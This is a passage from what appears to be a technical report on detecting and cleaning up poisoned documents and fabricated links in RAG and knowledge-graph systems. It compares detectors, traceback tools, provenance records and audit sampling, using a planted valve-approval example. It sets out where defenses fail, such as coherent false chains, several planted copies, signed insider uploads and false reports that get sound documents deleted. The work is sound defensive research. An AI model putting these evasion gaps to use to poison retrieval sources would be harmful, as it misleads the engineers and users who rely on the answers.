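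1. The program takes the question as an ordered list of simpler questions, one for each hop.
2. A small language model answers the first of these from the retrieved subgraph alone, listing every answer that the subgraph supports.
3. If there is exactly one answer, the program inserts it into the next question and continues.
4. If there is no answer, the program flags a *hop failure*. If there are several, it flags a *hop ambiguity*.

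In the paper's example, the correct answer to the first hop is Wisconsin, but poisoning can change it to Michigan. To make this concrete, suppose someone asks for the capital of the state where a certain company has its headquarters:

| Evidence in the subgraph | Hop 1: which state? | Hop 2: what is its capital? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Wisconsin | Madison | No flag |
| False link about the headquarters | Michigan | No answer | Hop failure |
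| False link about the capital | Wisconsin | Madison or Milwaukee | Hop ambiguity |
| False link about the headquarters, plus Michigan's real capital | Michigan | Lansing | No flag |

When a subgraph is flagged, HoG-GRAG tries to repair it before the main model sees it. It goes through the hops again, and where a hop has several answers, it takes the first and keeps the others in reserve. If the subgraph has no answer for a hop, HoG-GRAG searches the whole graph. If that fails, it returns to a reserved answer from an earlier hop. If none are in reserve, it goes back one hop and searches the whole graph for a different answer there. The main model receives only the links that support the chosen chain.

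For the hop failure in the second row, the program would first search the whole graph for Michigan's capital. If it found nothing, it would return to the headquarters question, where it could find the true link to Wisconsin. But a graph that covers American states would probably contain Lansing, and the program would then accept that answer without rechecking Michigan.

The ambiguity in the third row has no later hop to help choose between Madison and Milwaukee, so the program picks the answer whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for the earlier hop. When answers tie, it can pick the wrong one. In one test question, about when Old Trafford Cricket Ground opened, 1857 and 1860 got the same score, and the program chose 1860 instead of the correct answer, 1857.

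### How well HoG-GRAG worked

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG on two graph systems and two datasets, using 300 poisoned and 300 benign questions per dataset:

| System and dataset | Poisoned questions flagged | Benign questions flagged | Correct answers recovered | Recovered, as a share of all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 7.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% |
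| Microsoft GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 6.3% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 9.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 8.0% | 61.3% | 43.3% |

The last column is a recalculation. The paper reports recovery rates of 61.3% to 84.5% as shares of the poisoned questions, but these rates match whole numbers of questions only as shares of the flagged ones. In the first row, for example, HoG-GRAG flagged 248 questions and recovered the answers to 180 of them, which is 72.6% of the flagged questions but 60% of the 300 poisoned ones. On LightRAG and HotpotQA, more than half of the poisoned questions still had wrong answers.

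Those results are still much better than the alternatives. In the same paper, rewording the question or letting the model use its own knowledge left at least 90% of the attacks successful.

False positives are less of a problem here than with a detector that sends everything to a reviewer, because the repair is automatic. The repair takes three or four extra calls to a small model per question, and 97.7% to 99% of the benign questions still got the right answer. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found no statistically significant drop.

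However, losing even a few correct answers matters when poisoned questions are rare. On LightRAG and MuSiQue, seven of the 300 benign questions lost their correct answers, or 2.3%. At that rate in service, HoG-GRAG would fix more answers than it broke only if over 4% of all questions were poisoned. The break-even point is about 1.5% in the best case, Microsoft GraphRAG on HotpotQA. Some of the lost answers may reflect variation between runs, which would lower both figures. With 50 fabricated links in a million, a company might do better to log the flags for investigation and leave the answers unchanged.

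### Conditions the test took for granted

**HoG-GRAG's repair depends on the true links still being in the graph.** The attack in the test added links but didn't delete any. If an insider overwrites a true value, the repair has nothing to recover. The oxygen approval for V12 is a problem even without an overwrite. Parts catalogues usually list only what a part is approved for, so the graph probably never had a link stating that V12 was unsuitable for oxygen.

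HoG-GRAG treats each hop as having one right answer, but a question like "Which valves can go into an oxygen line?" might have 40. HoG-GRAG would flag this as an ambiguity every time, and its repair would keep only one valve.

**The question has two hops.** The tests used only two-hop questions. A question about V12's approval has one hop, so it has no later step where a false link could cause a failure. This matters because hop failures made up 71% to 84% of the detections.

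The method assumes that the question has been split correctly into simpler ones. MuSiQue supplies these simpler questions, and the researchers took those for HotpotQA from an existing collection. A company would need a model to split its questions, and a bad split could produce a hop with no answer even in a clean graph. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen.

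The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, and the poisoned set includes only those it got wrong afterwards. The detection rates therefore don't cover failed attacks. False positive rates may also be higher in real use, because people often ask questions that the graph can't answer, which would cause hop failures even without poison.

### When the false answer is coherent

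HoG-GRAG missed between 17% and 29% of the poisoned questions. One of them asked which conference Ron Baxter's former basketball team competes in. The first hop correctly led to the University of Texas team. For the second hop, the subgraph contained only a planted link to the Mid-American Conference, though the dataset's correct answer was the Big 12. Each hop had only one answer, so HoG-GRAG did not flag the question.

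In another case, the false link came first. The question was in which stadium Jeff Tisdel coached Nevada to a bowl victory. The poison changed the game from the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl to the Rose Bowl. The subgraph had only one stadium for the Rose Bowl, so the chain was complete but wrong, as with Michigan and Lansing.

Searching the whole graph at every hop might have caught the Baxter case, if the true link to the Big 12 was still there. It would also find more legitimate alternatives, which would raise more false alarms. It wouldn't help with V12, because the false approval has no competing link anywhere in the graph.

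### What the model pays attention to

Some detectors look inside the model while it writes an answer. As a language model produces each token, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the tokens it has already read. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, added up these weights for each retrieved document and divided by the document's length. Converting the results to shares w₁, w₂ and so on, which sum to 1, gives a measure of how evenly the model spreads its attention:

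H = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ.

Entropy (H) measures how evenly the model spreads its attention across documents. With five documents and equal attention, each share is 0.2 and H = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If one document gets 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each, H drops to about 1.23. Ren and colleagues found that H was lower when planted documents were present, because the model concentrated on them. They call this "attention collapse".

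They also found that the model was more confident in poisoned answers than in clean ones, and that poisoned answers varied less across ten repeats of the same question. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that comparing several answers was a weak defence, and means that a company can't treat a confident, consistent answer as a sign that the evidence is clean.

The D-SCAN detector feeds entropy and similar measures into a simple classifier. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three datasets when it used ten answers per question, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when it used one. Unlike the HoG-GRAG test, the D-SCAN test included attacks that failed to change the answer, and D-SCAN could often detect those too.

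D-SCAN needs access to the attention weights, so it won't work with a model that a company can use only through a provider's interface. Its classifier also has to be trained on examples of poisoned and clean answers, and all the poison in the tests came from one attack, PoisonedRAG. The choice of questions may also have improved the results, because all three datasets consist of multi-hop questions, for which a sound answer usually draws on more than one document. But if V12's data sheet is the only document that gives its pressure class, the model will probably, and correctly, concentrate its attention on that sheet.

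### Comparing the retrieved documents

A company that can't see inside its model can still check whether the retrieved documents support the same answer. The most direct method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one planted document among ten still succeeded against RobustRAG between 3% and 40% of the time. RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, perhaps because its multi-hop questions often can't be answered from one document.

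RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues built, doesn't generate separate answers. It measures how each document changes the internal state of a second, smaller model:

1. The smaller model reads the question alone, then the question with each document in turn. The change in its internal state is a list of numbers for each document.
2. The program subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the topic that the documents share.
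3. It finds a central point for what remains, using a type of median that a few extreme documents can't move far.
4. It scores each document by its distance from this centre and from its nearest neighbours, discards the outliers and passes at most half of the documents to the main model.

RAGuard, by Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, removes documents one at a time instead. The main model answers with all five retrieved documents, then answers five more times with a different document missing each time. The score for document i is

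Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ),

where sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that document is missing. RAGuard removes the document with the highest score.

Suppose leaving out a fake bulletin changes the answer from "V12 has oxygen approval" to "the documents list no oxygen approval". If the similarity is 0.4 and the uncertainty falls by 0.2, the bulletin scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If leaving out the data sheet gives a similarity of 0.95 and no fall in uncertainty, the data sheet scores 0.05. RAGuard then removes the bulletin.

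If there are two fake bulletins, leaving out either one would change little because the other still supports the false approval. Both would get low scores, so RAGuard would probably miss them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose removing documents repeatedly, but haven't yet measured whether that works.

The published results come from very different tests:

| | RAGSentinel | RAGuard |
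|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | 10 | 5 |
| Planted documents among them | 1 | At most 1 |
| Attacks | PoisonedRAG and two others | False passages written by the researchers' own method |
| Attack success, undefended | 24% to 65% | 10.1% |
| Attack success, defended | 3% to 11% | 0% |
| Extra cost | About half a second per question | Six times as many model answers |

RAGuard's 0% attack success rate overstates its protection, because the attacks it was tested against seldom succeeded even without it. In the test, 10% of the material was poisoned. Each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, and the researchers ran each condition once. Zero successes in 190 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%, and zero in 33 with up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues haven't tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG and list doing so among their priorities.

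The evidence for RAGSentinel is stronger, but the method relies on sound documents outnumbering planted ones. With two planted documents among ten, attack success stayed below 14%. With four, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, even though most of the documents were still sound. With five, the number PoisonedRAG usually plants, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%. RAGSentinel therefore seems best suited to catching a single planted document, which clustering filters tend to miss.

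The method discards at least half of the documents, so it can also reduce accuracy when nobody has attacked the system. Quan and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, and with Mistral it was at most five percentage points. But with Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO, a dataset built from web searches.

Both methods can mistake useful information for poison. If V12's approval really has expired, the notice announcing this may contradict three older data sheets, and RAGSentinel could discard the notice. RAGuard could remove the only data sheet that gives V12's pressure class, because the answer would change without it. Kumar and colleagues list this kind of false positive among the method's known failures.

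### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

Removing a planted document from one answer leaves it in the store, where the next question can retrieve it. Traceback looks for the responsible documents after someone reports a wrong answer. The first such system for RAG was RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe as follows:

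1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The retriever fetches the five documents that best match the question.
3. A language model reads each one and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
4. The program sets aside the documents that do and fetches the best five from the rest of the store.
5. It repeats this until it has found five documents that don't push towards the reported answer.

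Suppose an engineer reports that the assistant wrongly listed V12 as suitable for oxygen. The first five documents retrieved might be three fake bulletins, V12's data sheet and a cleaning procedure. The program sets the bulletins aside and searches again, which returns the data sheet, the procedure and three new documents. If all five are sound, the search ends.

In tests of three attacks on three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the sound ones it examined. At the 2.7% rate, with five sound documents per search, it would wrongly flag about one document every seven searches. CleanBase had a similar false positive rate but flagged far more sound documents because it checked the whole store. A report of a wrong answer narrows the search to a handful of documents in which poison is much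 more common.

When the researchers also added wording to the planted texts to make them look harmless to the judging model, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of them. It doesn't work against attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the reported answer then gives too little information about which text caused it.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, present a later system in *Who Taught the Lie?* and report that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the answer. They also warn against examining only the top-ranked documents, since planted texts ranked just below can replace those that are removed. RAGForensics partly avoids this by retrieving documents again, but it stops after finding five sound ones, so a planted text ranked lower could remain in the store.

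Their own system, RAGOrigin, searches further down the ranking. It has the model answer from the first five documents alone, then from the next five, and so on, until half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores every document it has covered on three measures:

- how similar the document is to the question, according to their embeddings
- how easily a language model can predict the question after reading the document
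- how likely the model is to give the wrong answer after reading the document

RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them and splits the documents into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. It treats the high-scoring group as poisoned. This avoids a fixed threshold, but it always labels some documents as poisoned, even if a model's own mistake caused the wrong answer.

RAGForensics tests for such mistakes by removing the documents it has flagged and rerunning the question. If the wrong answer comes back, the program classifies it as not caused by an attack. This can distinguish an error in the knowledge base from one in the model's memory, but not a fabrication from an honest mistake. If a clerk had typed V12 instead of V21 in a genuine bulletin, RAGForensics would flag that bulletin just as it would a planted one.

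Traceback also depends on correct reports. If someone reports a true answer as false, RAGForensics will look for the documents that support that answer. An attacker could use this to get a sound data sheet deleted, so a person should review the blamed documents before anyone removes them. Traceback also needs someone to notice the error, and if the engineer believes the oxygen approval, nobody will file a report.

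### From a trace to a clean-up

In an ordinary RAG store, deleting a planted document removes its text from future answers. A GraphRAG system may keep copies of the false claim in links, descriptions and community summaries, as LightRAG's descriptions did in He's experiments. The parts company would therefore need to do more after tracing V12's false approval to a bulletin:

1. Withdraw the bulletin from the index, but keep a copy as evidence.
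2. Use provenance records to find every link that came from it, and remove those that no sound document supports.
3. Regenerate the descriptions and summaries that drew on it.
4. Check other documents from the same account or source, especially those that arrived around the same time.
5. Ask the reported question again, along with other questions that depend on the same link.

The last step matters because one false relation can affect several questions, and users may have reported only one. If the system logged the links it retrieved for each answer, the company could also find past answers that relied on the false approval and warn the engineers who received them. The named owner of that part of the graph would decide what to remove.

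RAGForensics' test for model mistakes can give the company a wrong result here. Suppose someone had typed the false approval straight into the graph, or the company had deleted the bulletin but not the link. The assistant would still recommend V12 after the traced documents were removed, and RAGForensics would report no attack. In a GraphRAG system, the company should also check the retrieved links before it attributes the recommendation to a model mistake.

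## Checking links against their sources and outside evidence

After finding the link behind a doubtful answer, a reviewer next checks the evidence for that link. The plausibility scores described earlier measure only how well a link fits the rest of the graph, so a planted approval can fit perfectly and still cite a document that doesn't exist or that the supplier never issued.

For the link (Valve V12, approved for, oxygen service), the reviewer has to find out whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the link and whether the link is true. The answers depend on how the link got into the graph:

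| How the link got in | Does the source exist? | Does it support the link? | Is the link true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider typed it in without a source | No | No | No |
| An insider typed it in and cited V12's real data sheet | Yes | No | No |
| The extractor confused V21 with V12 | Yes | No | No |
| An attacker planted a fake supplier bulletin | Only in the company's own folder | Yes | No |
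| The approval was genuine but has expired | Yes | Yes | No longer |

A program that only checks whether the file exists will find the fake bulletin, so someone has to ask the supplier whether it issued the bulletin. A source check gives the same result for the insider's false citation and the extractor's mistake, so it can show that a link lacks support but not whether anyone planted it.

### What to record about each link

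A reviewer can check a link against its source only if the system recorded that source. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) sets out a framework for evaluating graphs that language models build from documents. The paper's example pipeline stores each triple with the sentence it came from and that sentence's document, section, subsection, paragraph number and sentence number. The pipeline also saves its output after each processing step, so a reviewer can see whether a mistake arose when the model read the sentence or later, for example when the software merged two valves into one node.

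Those fields are enough to find the passage, but investigating an attack takes more. For V12's approval, a fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Bulletin 114, page 2, third sentence | Comparing the link with the wording |
| Document hash | A short code computed from the text | Showing whether anyone has changed the document since |
| Extractor version | Model, prompt and software release | Finding other links that a faulty release produced |
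| Writer | The account that uploaded the bulletin | Finding whatever else that account added |
| Time | 14 March, 02:10 | Finding items that arrived together |

GraphRAG software merges repeated mentions of a relationship, so a link may need several provenance records. If the system kept only the latest, a reviewer who withdrew a fake bulletin might also delete a link that a genuine data sheet supports. The records also need write permissions separate from those for the links, since an attacker who can edit both can make them agree.

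### How TRIAGE validates a triple

TRIAGE treats validation as a yes-or-no judgement on one complete triple. The judgement covers whether the source text supports the triple, whether the triple obeys the schema, and whether it contradicts other triples. Several of the framework's measures bear on support:

- The *evidence attribution rate* is the share of triples with a stored source passage. It counts a passage whether or not it supports the triple.
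- The *entailment ratio* comes from a model that reads the passage and then the triple written as a sentence. The model estimates the probability that the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and the ratio is the average probability of support.
- *Cross-source corroboration* is the share of triples that the extractor found in at least two documents.
- The *triple confidence score* measures how sure the extracting model was as it wrote the triple. If it gave the n tokens of the triple probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n). Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 give about 0.90.

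Suppose an attacker has planted three bulletins, each containing the sentence "Valve V12 is approved for oxygen service." Valve V30's genuine approval appears only in a hard-to-read table in one data sheet. V12's link then has a source passage, a very high probability of support, three source documents and high extractor confidence. It scores at least as well as V30's link on every measure.

A company would learn little from the averages, because the entailment ratio would fall by at most 0.00005 even if all 50 fabricated links in the parts graph had no support. The company would need to look at the scores of individual links.

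TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues designed TRIAGE mainly to locate faults in extraction and retrieval. They call it a theoretical framework with a proof of concept, in which they tested the measures for question answering but not the ones above. TRIAGE therefore has no measured detection rate for fabricated links.

### When the extractor misreads a true source

The support check is better suited to honest extraction errors, which can be very common. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built graphs from medical papers about diabetes and scored their factuality. A graph made by a general language model with 32 billion parameters scored 40.2%, while one made by their own small, specialised model scored 69.8%. Cleaning raised the scores to 55.6% and 76.9%. The developers of the better-scoring method ran the comparison, but even their cleaned graph fell well short of 100%.

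Errors on that scale would make an attack hard to find. If only 5% of the million links in the parts graph lacked support, a perfect support check would flag 50,000 links. The check would catch fabricated links that someone had typed in without a supporting source, but it would miss those that came from fake bulletins.

An extractor might shorten a bulletin's statement that V12 "may be approved for oxygen service after further tests" to "approved for". To prevent such errors, TRIAGE's example pipeline instructs the extractor to keep negations and words such as "may" in the relation. For part numbers, a program can check that the exact string "V12" appears in the passage, which would catch a confusion with V21. This check would also flag a correct sentence that begins "It is also approved", so the program should look at the surrounding sentences too.

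A strict entailment check might similarly reject sound inferences that no sentence states, such as Quantum Systems' ownership of NeoChip. Using the extracting model as the checker could let wrong links through, because a model that misread a sentence once may well misread it again. Using a different model helps, and for an oxygen approval, a person should read the passage.

### RAGShield

A fake bulletin passes the support check, so the company needs some way to tell that it didn't come from the supplier. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, borrows one from software security, where developers sign their programs so that others can detect a substitute. Each document gets a record containing:

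- a hash of its text
- its source and a trust score for that source
- a timestamp
- a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce
- a code identifying that key

The system rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures before they enter the store. A company could also run this check on an existing store to list every document without a valid signature, though the list would include many genuine documents. Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system yet, and suggests weaker substitutes, such as confirming the web address or comparing several official sources.

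RAGShield also uses the trust score in retrieval, multiplying it by the document's similarity to the question. Trust scores run from 0.1 for unknown sources to 1.0 for the most authoritative. Suppose the fake bulletin has a similarity of 0.90, while V12's data sheet has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.8. If the bulletin comes from an unknown source, it gets 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the data sheet gets 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64. But if an employee signs the bulletin with a valid key, its trust score is also 0.8, so it gets 0.72 and ranks first.

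To catch insiders, RAGShield compares each new document with the existing ones:

1. It flags a *contradiction* if the similarity between the new document and an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92. The idea is that a document on the same topic with different wording may make a different claim.
2. It flags a document as *uncorroborated* if too few existing documents have a similarity to it of at least 0.75.
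3. It flags an *outlier* if the document's similarity to the average for its topic is below 0.70.

Patil tested this on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions. The first five rows below involve 63 added documents, and the last involves 20 existing passages in which an insider changed a single number. Each figure is the attack success rate:

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures alone | All layers |
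|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive attacker with a valid signature and fake supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

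Signatures did nothing against insiders who add documents. They prove who submitted a document, not that its contents are true.

The zeros in the last column need more caution. With 200 questions, they are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 1.9%. RAGShield also kept both attack success and false positives at 0% at every threshold Patil tried, which suggests the test was easy. The set-up lists 63 new attack documents but no legitimate new ones, and the insider checks apply only to new documents. The false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often those checks would flag a genuine bulletin.

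RAGShield could flag genuine bulletins quite often, because its "contradiction" check measures similarity instead of comparing claims. A genuine bulletin that confirms V12's nitrogen approval might have a similarity of 0.85 to an authoritative data sheet, and RAGShield would flag it. A copy of that data sheet with "nitrogen" changed to "oxygen" would probably score above 0.92 and pass. In Patil's own test, passages with one changed number had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals.

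Patil reports a clear failure on edits to existing documents and sensibly proposes storing a hash of each approved document and requiring a new approval whenever the hash changes. The same method would work for links, but like a comparison of snapshots, it can't tell a false change from a genuine revision.

Finding poison that is already in the store is harder, because RAGShield assumes that the existing documents are sound. With 2% of them poisoned beforehand, no attacks succeeded. At 5%, the success rate was 5.7%, and from 10% to 20% it was 12.9%. A large company could still be at risk below 2%, because V12's approval depends on the few documents that discuss V12. If there are four and three are fake bulletins, a new document that looks out of place may be the genuine one.

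### Asking a language model, with and without a web search

Some checkers skip the cited source and ask a language model whether the link is true. Shami and colleagues, who found that such models were too unreliable for checking real graphs, also tested them with evidence from the web:

1. A model rewrites the triple as an ordinary sentence and generates up to ten questions about it.
2. A ranking program picks the three questions closest in meaning to the sentence.
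3. Software searches Google for the sentence and those three questions, and collects up to 100 pages for each.
4. It removes pages from the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia pages when the fact comes from DBpedia.
5. It selects the ten most relevant documents and gives passages from them to the model, which answers "true" or "false".

Without the fourth step, the check would be circular. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, so finding the same statement on Wikipedia would confirm only that the software had copied it correctly.

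The table gives F1 scores for detecting false facts. F1 combines the detection rate and precision, and a perfect score is 1. Each range covers five models: Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Share of facts that are true | F1 from memory | F1 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

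FactBench's false facts are artificial, while people found those in the DBpedia and YAGO datasets by checking samples of real graphs. Searching the web helped a lot on FactBench, only slightly on DBpedia and hardly at all on YAGO.

Base rates explain much of YAGO's result. Only about 14 of its 1,386 facts are false. If a checker flags 200 facts and three of them are false, then

F1 = 2 × 3 / (200 + 14) ≈ 0.03.

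Shami and colleagues blame a bias towards answering "true", but this doesn't fit GPT-4o mini's results. Its scores imply that it rejected about two-thirds of YAGO's true facts when it relied on memory with the simplest prompt.

Even the most accurate checker on YAGO, Mistral with web search, made 108 mistakes. At most about 14 of these could be false facts it missed, so it must have rejected about 7% of the true ones. At that rate it would flag about 70,000 correct links in the parts graph. Newer and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show how many fewer.

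The search is also slow. Collecting the web pages took about six minutes per fact. At that rate, checking a million links one at a time would take more than 11 years. Software can fetch pages in parallel, but it makes more sense to check only new links or those that another detector has flagged.

### Private and recent facts

A web search can't confirm most facts about V12, because the company never published them. The model then has to guess, and Shami and colleagues allowed it only "true" or "false" as a verdict. Even with public facts from DBpedia, 11% to 13% of each open model's mistakes were classed as cases where the retrieved text lacked the relevant details.

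The obvious remedy is to allow a third verdict, "not enough evidence". *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (2025) describes a set of test questions that could show whether a model uses this verdict properly. In 30% of the questions, the model's memory gives the right answer and the outside evidence gives a wrong one. In another 30%, only the outside evidence gives the right answer, and in a further 30%, neither does. A question about V12's approval belongs in this last group if the only document about it is a fake bulletin, and a checker that answers "true" is then just repeating the bulletin.

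A checker could also reject a true link because the fact is too recent. If a certifier approved V12 last week, the web may still show the old status. Outdated benchmark labels can also make a checker seem less accurate than it is. The DBpedia facts come from a 2015 version of the graph, and the benchmark counts a fact as true if that version supports it, so a model that correctly reports a later change would be marked wrong.

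For private and recent facts, the company usually has to ask whoever issued the approval. A reviewer can look up V12's certificate number in the certifier's register, or call the certifier using a number that didn't come from the bulletin. The reviewer should add the result and the date to the link's provenance record, so that someone knows when to check again.

### Comparing with a second graph

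If the certifier publishes its register as structured data, software can make the comparison. It has to match V12 to the right entry, match "approved for" to the register's own term, and compare values, units and dates. The result is a match, a conflict or no entry. A conflict deserves immediate attention, but a missing entry doesn't prove fabrication unless the register is complete.

This approach is more practical in medicine, which has large curated graphs. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used one such graph to screen text written by models whose training data had been deliberately corrupted. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8% but didn't change scores on standard benchmarks.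 The screen looked for medical phrases in the output and flagged those with no matching relation in the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

Those two figures imply a precision of about 80%, or roughly one false alarm for every four correct flags. Precision would be far lower on a graph where only one link in 20,000 is fabricated. The study also tested model output rather than a stored knowledge base, though a company could check stored links the same way. The method's success depended on a graph that already held most of the relevant medical relations, and few private catalogues have an equivalent.

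The software also needs to account for what the relations mean. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness compared ways of checking 108,675 written claims against DBpedia. A method that used 29 hand-made features of the graph was right 66.5% of the time, and graph neural networks reached about 70%. A language model given the relevant part of the graph as text reached 92.7%. It could use the wording of the relations to distinguish "approved for" from "prohibited in".

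Automated comparisons still differ from human judgement. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which checks models' answers against a knowledge graph, agreed with people 87.7% of the time on individual facts and 79.2% of the time on whether an answer described the right entity. A reviewer should therefore look at each conflict before anyone deletes a link.

A second graph may contain the same poison. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could use model-written text to corrupt graphs built from the medical literature. If two graphs are built from the same journals, one fake paper could put the same false link in both. A register that the certifier maintains from its own test records doesn't have this weakness, although an attacker could still break into it.

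### When sources copy each other

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues write that a triple is "far more likely to be true" if software extracted it independently from two or more documents. Independence is essential. Suppose each of two catalogues has a 5% chance of wrongly listing V12 as approved for oxygen. If their compilers worked separately, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If one copied the other, the chance is 5%. If an attacker wrote both, the calculation doesn't apply.

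TRIAGE's corroboration measure counts distinct documents, so three bulletins from one attacker count as three sources. Counting origins would be better. If two distributors' catalogues and a trade website all took V12's approval from Bulletin 114, they count as one origin, and the reviewer should check that bulletin. Provenance records can reveal such copying within the company's store. For outside documents, a reviewer can look for shared misprints, identical phrases or the same certificate number, though an attacker who rewrites each text can remove most of these signs.

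Copying also affects panels of models. When Shami and colleagues had four models vote, 14% to 26% of votes were tied without a web search, compared with 6% to 9% with one. They caution that some of the added agreement may come from the models reading the same evidence. Four models that read the same fake bulletin could all vote for V12's approval.

Evidence from the web may be poisoned too. In the Apollo 9 case, a checker that searched for the wristband would have found the invented reviews that had misled the chatbots. Removing the graph's own sources, as Shami and colleagues do, wouldn't have helped, because the reviews were on other sites. A checker can avoid many planted pages by searching only a short list of approved sites, such as those of certifiers and regulators. It will then find evidence for fewer links, and it should return "not enough evidence" for the rest.

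## Periodic audits and the arithmetic of sampling

Checking a link against its evidence takes a person several minutes, or longer if it means calling a certifier. At five minutes each, the million links in the parts graph would take one person about 50 years. A company can instead audit the graph, which means checking a selection of links at regular intervals:

1. Someone saves a snapshot, so that everyone checks the same version of the graph.
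2. A program chooses links from it. The snapshot has to come first, because an insider who knew the selection in advance could clean up those links.
3. People check each chosen link against its source and, where possible, against outside evidence.
4. They record a verdict, the evidence, the date and their names.
5. The company corrects the false links and looks for others from the same account or document. The owner of that part of the graph signs off the result.

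Human reviewers, like automated checkers, need more verdicts than "true" and "false". An expired approval is outdated, and a link that rests on an untraceable bulletin is unresolved. If 140 checks find 120 correct links, 8 false ones and 12 unresolved ones, the share of correct links in the sample could be from 86% to 94%. Reporting only the higher figure would mean assuming that every untraceable bulletin is genuine.

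A company may audit a graph to estimate what share of its links are correct, or to find links that someone planted. About 130 checks are often enough for a rough estimate, but finding planted links can take tens of thousands.

### Estimating overall accuracy

The simplest method is random sampling, in which every link has the same chance of selection. If people check 140 random links from the parts graph and 126 are correct, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, so the estimate needs an interval around it. For a sample of n links with a share p correct, the textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is

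p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here the Wald interval runs from 85% to 95%. But *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2024) shows that the formula breaks down when nearly every link in the sample is correct. If a graph is 90% accurate and the first 30 links sampled happen to be correct, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, and the auditors would wrongly report perfect accuracy with no uncertainty.

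Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If all 30 links in a sample of 30 are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy runs from 89% to 100%. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated audits. In 1,000 repeated audits of the YAGO facts described earlier, 99% of which are correct, the Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it more than 95% of the time.

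The number of checks an audit needs hardly depends on the size of the graph. In these tests, auditors drew facts in small batches and stopped once the margin of error was five percentage points or less. With random sampling and the Wilson interval, this took an average of 116 checks on a set of 1,860 facts, 132 on a graph of 3 million and 131 on one of 101 million. All three were about 90% accurate, although the two larger ones had artificial labels. At 50% accuracy, an audit needs more than 370 checks.

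### Making the checks cheaper

Someone who has just found V12's data sheet can check a second fact about V12 more quickly than a fact about an unfamiliar valve. Cluster sampling takes advantage of this by choosing entities first and then checking several links for each. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, set out to reduce human effort while keeping a statistical guarantee. The method they favoured, two-stage weighted cluster sampling, works like this:

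1. A program chooses entities with probability proportional to the number of links that start from each.
2. It picks a few of those links at random, usually three to five per entity.
3. People check them, and the average of the entities' accuracies is the estimate for the graph.

The weighting in the first step gives entities with many links their proper influence on the result. Because of the limit in the second step, checkers don't have to review all 2,000 links of a large entity.

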